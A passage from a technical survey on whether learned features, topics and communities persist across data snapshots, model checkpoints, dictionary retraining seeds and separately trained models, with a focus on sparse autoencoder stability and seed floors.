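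Linking each snapshot only to the one before also lets identity drift. Suppose a community replaces 20% of its members at every step and nobody returns. Neighbouring snapshots have a Jaccard index of 0.67, so the timeline continues. After ten steps, only about 11% of the original members remain, and the Jaccard index between the first and last versions is 0.06, so a direct comparison would find two different communities. The same could happen to a latent followed through many checkpoints. A claim that "the feature persisted from step 1,000 to the end" should therefore mean that the feature matches between those two checkpoints. Otherwise, the claim should be only that it matched between each pair of consecutive checkpoints.

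Thresholds matter less when most overlaps are near 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues found 53 to 69 clusters of computers a day over 20 days, and reported that their choice of thresholds had little effect. Of the clusters made up mainly of known scanning projects and botnets, 85% survived from one day to the next and 2% split. Of the other clusters, 72% survived. This difference is expected, since the known groups should be more stable, but it doesn't show that the individual splits were real.

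Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007) matched communities across snapshots differently in a study of phone users and scientific co-authors. They combined the links from two consecutive snapshots into one joint network and found the communities in it. Their algorithm builds communities from cliques, small groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Adding links can't break up a clique, so each community from either snapshot lies wholly inside one joint community. If a joint community contains one community from each snapshot, those two correspond. If it contains more, they matched the closest pairs first, and any community left over has appeared, vanished, split off or merged.

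This removes many unlikely matches before any threshold is applied, but the guarantee depends on the algorithm. Most clustering methods can rearrange every group when given more data, and so can dictionary learning. A latent learned from two checkpoints together need not contain, or even resemble, any latent learned from either one alone.

### Starting from the previous fit

A second approach keeps the topic numbering fixed by updating an existing model instead of fitting each snapshot from scratch. RollingLDA, which Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer (2021) applied to about two million *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020, first fits LDA to an initial period. As each new batch of articles arrives, it assigns their words to topics while holding fixed the assignments of articles from the recent past, so topic 7 starts with its previous vocabulary. The user chooses how far back those earlier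 articles go.

The number of topics is fixed, so topics never formally appear or vanish. A new theme can enter only by taking over part of an existing topic. Suppose topic 7 has been about an oil crisis that newspapers stop covering, and a new war fits none of the other topics well. Topic 7 may then take in words about the war, and once the articles about oil drop out of the memory, only the number of the old topic remains. Rieger and colleagues therefore compare each topic's word distribution with its own earlier versions and treat a sudden fall in similarity as a sign of a break.

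Online LDA, by Hoffman, Blei and Bach (2010), also carries topics from batch to batch, but for speed rather than to follow change. After batch t, it replaces the current topics λ with

(1 − ρₜ)λ + ρₜλ̂,

where λ̂ is what the topics would be if the whole collection looked like the latest batch. The weight ρₜ shrinks as t grows. If it shrinks as 1/t, for example, the hundredth batch has a weight of only 1%, and a theme that first appears there hardly moves the topics at all. This is sensible if all the batches come from one unchanging collection, which is what the method assumes. If the themes change, stable topics may only reflect a small step size.

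If the memory is short, a component's number can come to refer to a different theme without any signal. A long memory or a small update step can preserve an old theme after the data have changed. Researchers who start each fit from the previous one therefore still need to compare each component's content before and after the update.

### Fitting snapshots together with smooth change

The third approach makes continuity part of what the model optimizes. In evolutionary clustering, which Chakrabarti, Kumar and Tomkins introduced in 2006, each new clustering has to fit the current data while staying close to the previous clustering. It maximizes

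(fit to the current snapshot) − c · (difference from the previous clustering),

where the user sets c. With c = 0, every snapshot stands alone. Strictly, this lies between the second approach and the third, since it fits one snapshot at a time but includes the past in the objective.

To see what the penalty does in one dimension, suppose a cluster had its centre at 2 and the current data are centred on 6. If both terms are squared distances, the new centre m minimizes (m − 6)² + c(m − 2)², which gives m = (6 + 2c)/(1 + c). With c = 1, the centre is at 4, where there may be no data. This may be a good estimate if the cluster is moving and the measurements are noisy. But if the old cluster dissolved and an unrelated one formed at 6, the method misrepresents the change as a gradual move. According to *The least sample size essential for detecting changes in clustering solutions*, early versions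 of evolutionary clustering could not detect new clusters emerging or old ones ageing, and a later version added density-based clustering to address this.

Dynamic topic models, by Blei and Lafferty (2006), fit all the time periods at once. Each topic k has a score for every word in every period. The vector of scores βₜ,ₖ follows a random walk,

βₜ,ₖ ~ Normal(βₜ₋₁,ₖ, σ²I),

and the probability of word w in the topic is exp(βₜ,ₖ,w) divided by the sum of such terms over the whole vocabulary. Blei and Lafferty fitted 20 topics to 30,000 articles from *Science* published between 1881 and 1999. The model could follow a subject such as atomic physics through a century in which most of its vocabulary changed, which would defeat a direct comparison of the first and last word lists.

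The strength of the assumption depends on σ. If σ = 0.1, a tenfold rise in exp(β) for one word within a single period requires β to rise by 2.3, or 23 standard deviations. Spread over a hundred periods, the same rise is unremarkable. The model therefore tends to smooth a sudden change into a gradual one. It also uses later documents to estimate earlier topics, so if a word became common in 1940, its estimated probability in 1938 can be higher as a result. Anyone using such a model to date when a theme appeared has to allow for this blurring in both directions.

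Topics again cannot be born or die, because the number of topics is fixed and the exponential is never zero, so all 20 exist in every period. A topic can become very rare in the documents, but an analyst who wants to call that a death must choose a threshold, as in MONIC. When few documents use a topic, the model estimates its word distribution mostly from neighbouring periods. It still produces a full list of top words, which may look like evidence that the theme was present.

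Matching separate fits tends to produce too many births and deaths, because any poor fit or strict threshold breaks a link, while smooth joint models tend to produce too few because they assume continuity. A feature's persistence in a joint model is therefore weak evidence of stability until someone checks that the model could have shown the feature vanishing.

### Splits that come from the size of the model

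Groups can also split when the data don't change. Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2022) use their software, alto, to fit topic models with increasing numbers of topics to the same data and link the topics of neighbouring models. They allow links of any strength between any two topics, so a topic can have several parents and several descendants.

One of their two methods links topics through the documents they share. For a topic in the smaller model and one in the larger, it multiplies the two topics' shares in each document and adds up the products. Suppose two articles belong entirely to a broad economy topic in the smaller model. The larger model divides the first into 70% taxes and 30% financial crisis, and the second into 20% taxes and 80% financial crisis. The link from economy to taxes then has weight 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the link to the financial crisis has weight 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. About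 45% of the economy topic has gone to taxes and 55% to the financial crisis. Describing the split this way doesn't require a threshold or a choice of which descendant is the "real" survivor.

This method can also link topics that merely occur together. An article that is half economy and half sport in both models adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the link between economy and sport, although they share little vocabulary. The other method avoids this by comparing the topics' words. It moves each topic's total share of the documents from one model's topics to the other's, penalizes moves between topics with different word distributions, and finds the plan with the lowest total penalty.

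Fukuyama and colleagues use the resulting graph to separate topics that persist across many model sizes from those that appear only briefly, and to see which topics split into recognizable parts as the model grows. In a graph of this kind, the 800-token latent would have one link of 0.75 and another of 0.25, but a reader would still have to choose a cutoff to count how many new features appeared.

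A new dictionary can likewise split a feature that has not changed in the model. Rosvall and Bergstrom (2010) dealt with a similar ambiguity in citation networks. According to Greene and colleagues, the pair randomly resampled and reclustered each snapshot many times to find which clusters were significant before interpreting any change between snapshots. For dictionaries, the simplest comparable test is to retrain the SAE on an unchanged checkpoint. If the 800-token latent splits there too, its split between checkpoints is not evidence that the model changed.

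## Retraining the dictionary while the model stays fixed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from a fixed model, in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. For one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, an open language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them.

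Paulo and Belrose matched latents between dictionaries by running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same share, so one-to-one matching does not explain the low figure.

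Unmatched latents are called orphans, and not all of them are noise. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically written explanation predicted its firing well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two latents was 0.10. The share of latents found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds.

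The share of latents that fail to match in such a test is the seed floor. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, it is 70% for the Llama dictionaries and 58% for the Pythia ones. Any comparison of two checkpoints needs this number. If the floor is 25% and 40% of latents go unmatched between two checkpoints, subtraction attributes 15 points to the change in the model. If the seed and the model change act independently, the share x of latents that the model change removed satisfies 0.75(1 − x) = 0.60, which gives 20%. Either way, the floor corrects only the total and doesn't identify which unmatched latents reflect a change in the model. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, which would at least make the floor available.

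Published floors may also be too low. As Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes*, randomness comes from both the starting weights and the order of the data, and Paulo and Belrose varied only the weights. Dictionaries that are also trained on the data in different orders could agree less.

### The dispute over TopK dictionaries

On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs agreed less across seeds than SAEs with a ReLU activation and an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the latents' values), even at the same sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported the opposite. They paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the similarity of all the pairs, ignoring sign:

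(1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where aᵢ is a decoder direction in one dictionary and b_π(i) is its partner in the other. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries scored 0.82 and standard ones, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored 0.47. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.57.

These scores are averages, so 0.82 does not mean 82% of latents matched. They also include dead latents, which almost never fire and so receive little training. If 40% of a dictionary's latents are dead and average 0.15, while the live ones average 0.70, the score is 0.48. Song and colleagues found more dead latents in their standard SAEs than in their TopK ones, and Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose have suggested this as part of the explanation.

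The choice of settings matters too. Song and colleagues compared each type of SAE at whichever of several sparsity settings gave the highest consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose held sparsity equal. On Pythia-160M, the most consistent setting for both types was the sparsest one Song and colleagues tried.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the types on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%, using a cosine cutoff of 0.7. At similar sparsity, they found:

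| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's claim when sparsity is equal, but the most repeatable dictionary also reconstructs the activations worst. A researcher who picks an SAE type for its stability may therefore get one that captures less of what the model represents.

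Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect TopK to do well. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data must give approximately the same dictionary and latent values, apart from order and sign. They show that TopK SAEs learn the same directions if they reconstruct every activation perfectly from k latents, no two different combinations of k latents produce the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations. On a small artificial dataset designed to suit these conditions, TopK dictionaries reached an average similarity of 0.97 to the true directions, against 0.63 for standard ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to SAEs for language models because they don't reconstruct activations perfectly. In the TopK row above, about 11% of the variance is unexplained.

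### How often each latent comes back

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent i in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, Xᵢ, and estimated the latent's probability of reappearing as Xᵢ/95. The mean probability was about 0.75, which makes the seed floor about 25%.

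About half of the latents in that average reappeared in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none. The share of unstable latents fell at first with more training, but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Knowing each latent's probability of reappearing is much more useful than knowing the floor. If a latent reappears in 98% of dictionaries for the old model, a new dictionary for an unchanged model would lack it only 2% of the time. If it reappears in 50%, a new dictionary would lack it half the time, and three new dictionaries would all lack it one time in eight. An auditor who checks thousands of latents also has to expect some false alarms. Among 8,500 latents that each reappear 98% of the time, about 170 would be missing from any given new dictionary by chance.

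Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting some of each to zero. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance. When they fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2, its next-token predictions got only modestly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did considerably more damage to both. The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, so rarity alone can't explain the result. But the test averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal on one token in 100,000 would barely affect the results.

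Unstable latents also tend to fire on punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4%, compared with 32% for stable latents.

### Two sets of latents for one plane

A latent can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers the same part of activation space. For example, a model's activations might lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions around the centre. If the plane is a clock face, dictionary A could have three latents pointing to 3, 7 and 11 o'clock, and dictionary B could have three pointing to 1, 5 and 9 o'clock. In either dictionary, every activation lies on or between two neighbouring latents, so adding non-negative amounts of those two reproduces it exactly.

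The activation (2.5, 0.87) points slightly above 3 o'clock. In dictionary A, it is three times the 3 o'clock direction, (1, 0), plus one times the 11 o'clock direction, (−0.5, 0.87). In dictionary B, it is three times the 1 o'clock direction, (0.5, 0.87), plus two times the 5 o'clock direction, (0.5, −0.87). Both reconstructions are perfect and use two latents, so a TopK SAE's training loss favors neither dictionary. Which one the SAE learns depends on its initialization. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no directions match at a cutoff of 0.7, although both dictionaries describe the same plane.

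Two groups of latents span the same subspace if every direction in each group is a combination of directions in the other, even if no individual latents match. One measure of agreement is the fraction of the squared length of one group's unit-length directions that lies in the other group's subspace. This fraction is 1 for the two clock-face dictionaries. For a randomly chosen direction, its expected value is r/d, where r is the dimension of the subspace and d is the dimension of the whole space, so a plane in 768 dimensions would contain about 0.3% of the squared length by chance.

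If only the subspace is reproducible, only claims about the subspace carry over from one dictionary to another. For a plane, we can say how much of the activation lies in it, or what happens to the output when we remove it entirely. We can't say whether a particular latent in the plane, such as one labelled "capital letters", is still there. A plane can also persist through fine-tuning while the model changes how it uses the directions within that plane.

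Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The leading directions of the unstable latents in one dictionary accounted for the unstable latents in another nearly as well as for those in the first. The researchers also built an artificial dataset with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Across seeds, the dictionaries recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

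In GPT-2, though, the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents spread over about 59–65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with 80–81% for stable ones. Two unrelated groups that each filled 60% of the space would already overlap a good deal, so the finding is weaker than the clock-face picture suggests. In the extreme case, any two dictionaries that span the whole space span the same subspace, whatever their features are. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce instability and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

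### Predicting stability and trying to raise it

Few researchers have the compute to train 96 dictionaries per layer. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each value of k, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256.

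At k = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, and only about 16% of those that fired often enough to study were stable. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher k, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries the unstable share rose from 5% at k = 32 to 12% at k = 80. Song and colleagues' explanation is that when k exceeds the number of features present in an activation, the SAE can use the spare latents for near-duplicates, which may differ from run to run.

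Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on six statistics of each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fires. Given one stable and one unstable latent from the k = 64 dictionaries, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave 61%, and the best single statistic, neighbour crowding, gave 82%. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

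Crowded latents were more stable, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated directions to turn up in every run, and latents in a crowded region to have room to rotate. A latent in a crowded region could pass the cutoff by landing near an unrelated direction, so they also compared firing patterns. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent and its second-best match had at most 0.03, so most matches were real. The result need not conflict with the clock-face picture, since its three latents lie 120 degrees apart and are not crowded.

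The 87% applies to a fairly easy version of the task. Lim and colleagues left out the latents that are hardest to classify, those that matched in only one of the two other dictionaries. They also left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), which may be why frequency predicted so little. Song and colleagues found that the average similarity of matched latents rose from 0.51 for those firing less than 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for the most frequent, and much of that rise occurs below Lim and colleagues' cutoff. The classifier carried over to Pythia-160M with almost no loss. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. It then reached 77%, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

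Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to raise stability by penalizing large weights in the SAE. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's two-part rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left around 90% of the latents dead, with 1,699 of 16,384 still live at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE of that size would learn similar latents, but they did not test this.

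Their baseline also suggests that a seed floor from one study may not apply to another. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at k = 64 on the same layer of the same model. The two groups used different dictionary sizes and training recipes, and the length of training alone can have a large effect. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share of the latents they could classify was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

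Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many dictionaries and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. This method helps produce a dependable dictionary, but it requires training several others first. Starting every run from the same directions, as in the archetypal SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined, can also make dictionaries agree, but part of that agreement comes from the shared starting point.

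### Wider dictionaries split and absorb features

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its latents. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the small dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the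 small dictionary already covered that information, and the combined dictionary counts it twice.

A cosine similarity threshold of about 0.7 worked fairly well for separating latents that had a counterpart in a smaller dictionary from those that didn't. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. So when two dictionaries differ in size, many latents in the larger one will lack a match because the smaller one had no room for them.

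To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The second SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is only partial.

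The sparsity requirement explains why an SAE would learn such combinations. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, a dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser and reconstructs just as well, although it has no latent for "blue" and the model has no separate feature for blue squares.

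Absorption is a less visible version of the same problem. A latent for words that start with L may stop firing on "lion" because a latent for "lion" already includes the first-letter direction, so the SAE needs one fewer active latent. The general latent still appears to mean "starts with L", but it misses some of those words. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and measured it using first-letter latents in SAEs for Gemma models. The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

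Both effects can look like changes in the model. If a researcher compares a small dictionary from one checkpoint with a large one from a later checkpoint, "base64" may seem to split during training, and "starts with L" may seem to lose some of its words. Using the same width and k for both dictionaries removes this source of apparent change, but not the variation between seeds.

### Atomic features

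Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, interpret the evidence on dictionary size differently. They assume that each of a model's representations is a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one fixed list. From this they prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one.

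They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. With 4,096 latents, about 70% had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 latents. On one of the models, Gemini Embedding 2, they also retrained dictionaries of three sizes from a new seed. Their results, with those of the other studies that used a cutoff of 0.7, give these seed floors:

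| Study | Model | Latents | Seed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 8.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 13.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 25% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 45.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 58% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 70% |

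The rows differ in model, sparsity and matching rule (only Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match), but the floor also rises with width within Peng and colleagues' results. As width grew from 512 to 32,768, the matched share fell from 91.8% to 54.5%, while the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 17,856 and the number of unmatched latents from 42 to 14,912. Larger dictionaries therefore found many more reproducible directions, which fits Peng and colleagues' theory. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling share that SAEs diverge as they grow.

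The theory also predicts that features lost to splitting should reappear in a larger dictionary. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every text about a dog or cat also activates "pet". A dictionary with one latent learns something close to "pet". With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn all three atoms, but each text then needs two active latents instead of one.

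Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24% and 34%. At 131,072, the figures were back to 95% and 93%. But the larger dictionaries also used a higher k, and the dip disappeared when the small dictionaries had the same k as the largest. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

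However, raising k from 32 to 128 at width 4,096 lowered the share of Gemini latents with matches in all larger dictionaries from 72.6% to 58.7%. Together with the results on seeds, this suggests that raising k to reduce splitting can make a dictionary harder to reproduce. We also don't know whether the largest dictionary contains atoms. Peng and colleagues use its latents as stand-ins for atoms, but they did not test it across seeds, and nearly half the latents in a dictionary a quarter of its size failed to match.

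### Whether reappearance shows that a feature is real

A latent that reappears in every run is at least not an accident of one seed. There is also evidence that such latents reflect what the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received good automatic explanations. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise warn that high explanation scores do not show that an SAE has recovered learned features, and they recommend random models as a routine baseline. On this evidence, reappearance across runs is a better sign than a plausible label that a latent reflects something the model learned.

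Comparing dictionaries across seeds still tests the model and the training method together. All the dictionaries in these studies share an objective that rewards sparsity. If combining "blue" and "square" into one latent reduces the loss, it does so for every seed, so the combination can reappear in every run without being a separate feature of the model. Repeated runs of a topic model can agree on the wrong topics for much the same reason. Varying the width and type of SAE as well as the seed would catch some of these cases, because a combination that reduces the loss at one width may split into separate latents at another. Latents matched by direction may also differ in their effect on the output, which has to be tested separately.

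If a feature does not reappear when the dictionary is retrained, that is weak evidence that the feature is unreal. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The 80 best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions, but two complete dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.77 to each other. The dictionaries had found the true features, and the spare latents lowered the similarity between dictionaries.

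Rare features are the hardest to reproduce, because the SAE is trained on few examples of them and representing them well reduces its loss only slightly. A latent for an unusual but dangerous behaviour could easily be among the least reproducible in the dictionary, in which case an auditor who kept only the latents found in every run would discard it.

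## Training the model again from a new random start

Fine-tuning changes an existing set of weights, so we can ask what happened to a feature the model already had. We can't ask this about a model trained again from a new seed, because its weights don't develop from the old ones. If both models have a feature for French text, each learned it independently, so "the same feature" can only mean the same kind of feature. Researchers call the tendency of separate models to learn the same kinds of features universality, or convergent learning.

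### Why directions do not carry over

A transformer works equally well in any rotation of its residual stream, so models trained from different seeds can end up with different rotations. If the models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine between their directions is undefined.

McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. In the deeper layers, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed the other models' activations worse, on average, than a constant guess. McCann then ran pairs of models on the same text and stacked their activations into matrices A and B, with one row per token. The rotation that best maps B onto A, minimising ‖BR − A‖², is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BᵀA. After this rotation, the first model's SAE explained 85–99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

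Although reconstruction was good after the rotation, only 15–51% of latents, depending on the layer, had firing patterns that correlated above 0.5 between models. McCann also tested a tiny transformer trained on nested brackets. Its SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, nearly as much as the 98–99% for another seed's rotated activations. Most of the recovery there could therefore come from aligning the overall shape of the two sets of activations, whatever features they contain.

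One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the rest. When he trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, the closest decoder directions from different models had an average cosine above 0.9 in most layers. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the closest of 4,096 directions should typically have a cosine of about 0.16. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random directions and barely moved, as happened in *Feature Lottery?*. Until someone explains this result, a high cosine between separately trained models is poor evidence that they share features.

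Researchers have two ways to compare the models. They can correlate the features' firing patterns on the same inputs, or fit a map between the two activation spaces and compare features after applying it. A more flexible map will produce more agreement, so researchers have to test it on text they didn't use to fit it.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Early studies compared individual neurons in feed-forward or convolutional layers. These neurons may be in a different order in each model, but there is no arbitrary rotation to undo.

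Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached about 59% accuracy. The researchers recorded every unit's activations on the same images and looked for the most correlated unit in another network. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

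A unit without a counterpart may still be a combination of several units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all 256 did. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspaces in different networks, although the individual units differ. The clock-face dictionaries show the same pattern, but Li and colleagues' evidence covers only the first two layers. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they could not explain why.

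Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, repeated the exercise with GPT-2 models trained from five seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, the best match for any neuron will look fairly good by chance. To correct for this, they also computed the best match after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other model, which keeps most of the information but destroys the individual neurons. A neuron's score is

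ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (best correlation − best correlation after mixing),

and they call a neuron universal if ϱᵢ exceeds 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or 1.3%. In GPT-2 small, 4.2% did. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, for example, and another fires in medical text.

Two models could represent exactly the same features and still have almost no universal neurons, because they could distribute the features over neurons differently. The low percentages therefore don't show that the models have few features in common. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to features a and b, and a neuron in another responds equally to a and c. If the three features are independent and equally variable, the two neurons correlate at only 0.5, and they fail the test once the chance correlation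 is subtracted.

### From neurons to dictionaries

Dictionaries are supposed to undo this mixing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on one-layer transformers and compared the latents of two such models by their activations. They were agnostic about whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description, but they took the similarities between models as a sign that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

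In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to larger models of different sizes. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose firing correlated most with its own. They then tested whether the paired latents have similar geometry, for example whether latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" that point in similar directions in one model have partners that do the same in the other. They used measures that ignore rotation. The main one, SVCCA, finds the weighted combinations of coordinates in each space that correlate best across the paired latents, and averages those correlations.

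For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Lan and colleagues got a score of 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the latents at random. The 0.70 covers only the pairs that remained after filtering, usually about 10–30% of the total. The filters removed latents that fire mainly on punctuation or padding, pairs with no top-activating word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. The result is good evidence that part of each dictionary has a counterpart with similar geometry, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

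The score also depends heavily on the dictionaries. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same Pythia-70m model, matching layers scored only 0.376 on average, far below the score for the two Gemma models. They trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. In a one-layer story-writing model, two seeds scored 0.73, and excluding latents for full stops and padding raised this to 0.94. A score of 0.70 between models therefore means little without the score for two dictionaries of the same quality on one model. Matching rates need the same comparison, since under Paulo and Belrose's rule even two dictionaries for one unchanged model may share only 30% of their latents.

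### One dictionary for several models

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid differences between dictionaries by training a single dictionary for several models. They align the models first and then train an ordinary SAE, rather than fitting a crosscoder. Each model has one linear adapter into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks between these adapters. The training objective rewards recovering both a model's own activation and another model's activation on the same text. It also pulls representations of the same text together and pushes those of different texts apart.

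The four source models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, come from different developers. Kim and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on the models' shared space and recorded the 32 most active latents at each of 4,096 positions in held-out text. When two models were given the same text, the average Jaccard index between their sets of latents was 0.591 to 0.614. An index of 0.6 means that the two sets share 24 of their 32 latents. Kim and colleagues then added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its adapters. Pairs that included OLMo scored 0.602 to 0.613, although the dictionary's training data included nothing from it.

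### A reference value for the overlap

Kim and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of about 0.001 for randomly chosen latents. That baseline is too low, because some latents fire far more often than others. If five latents were active on nearly every text, two unrelated texts would have an index of at least 5/59, or about 0.08. A fairer baseline would be the overlap between two models reading different texts.

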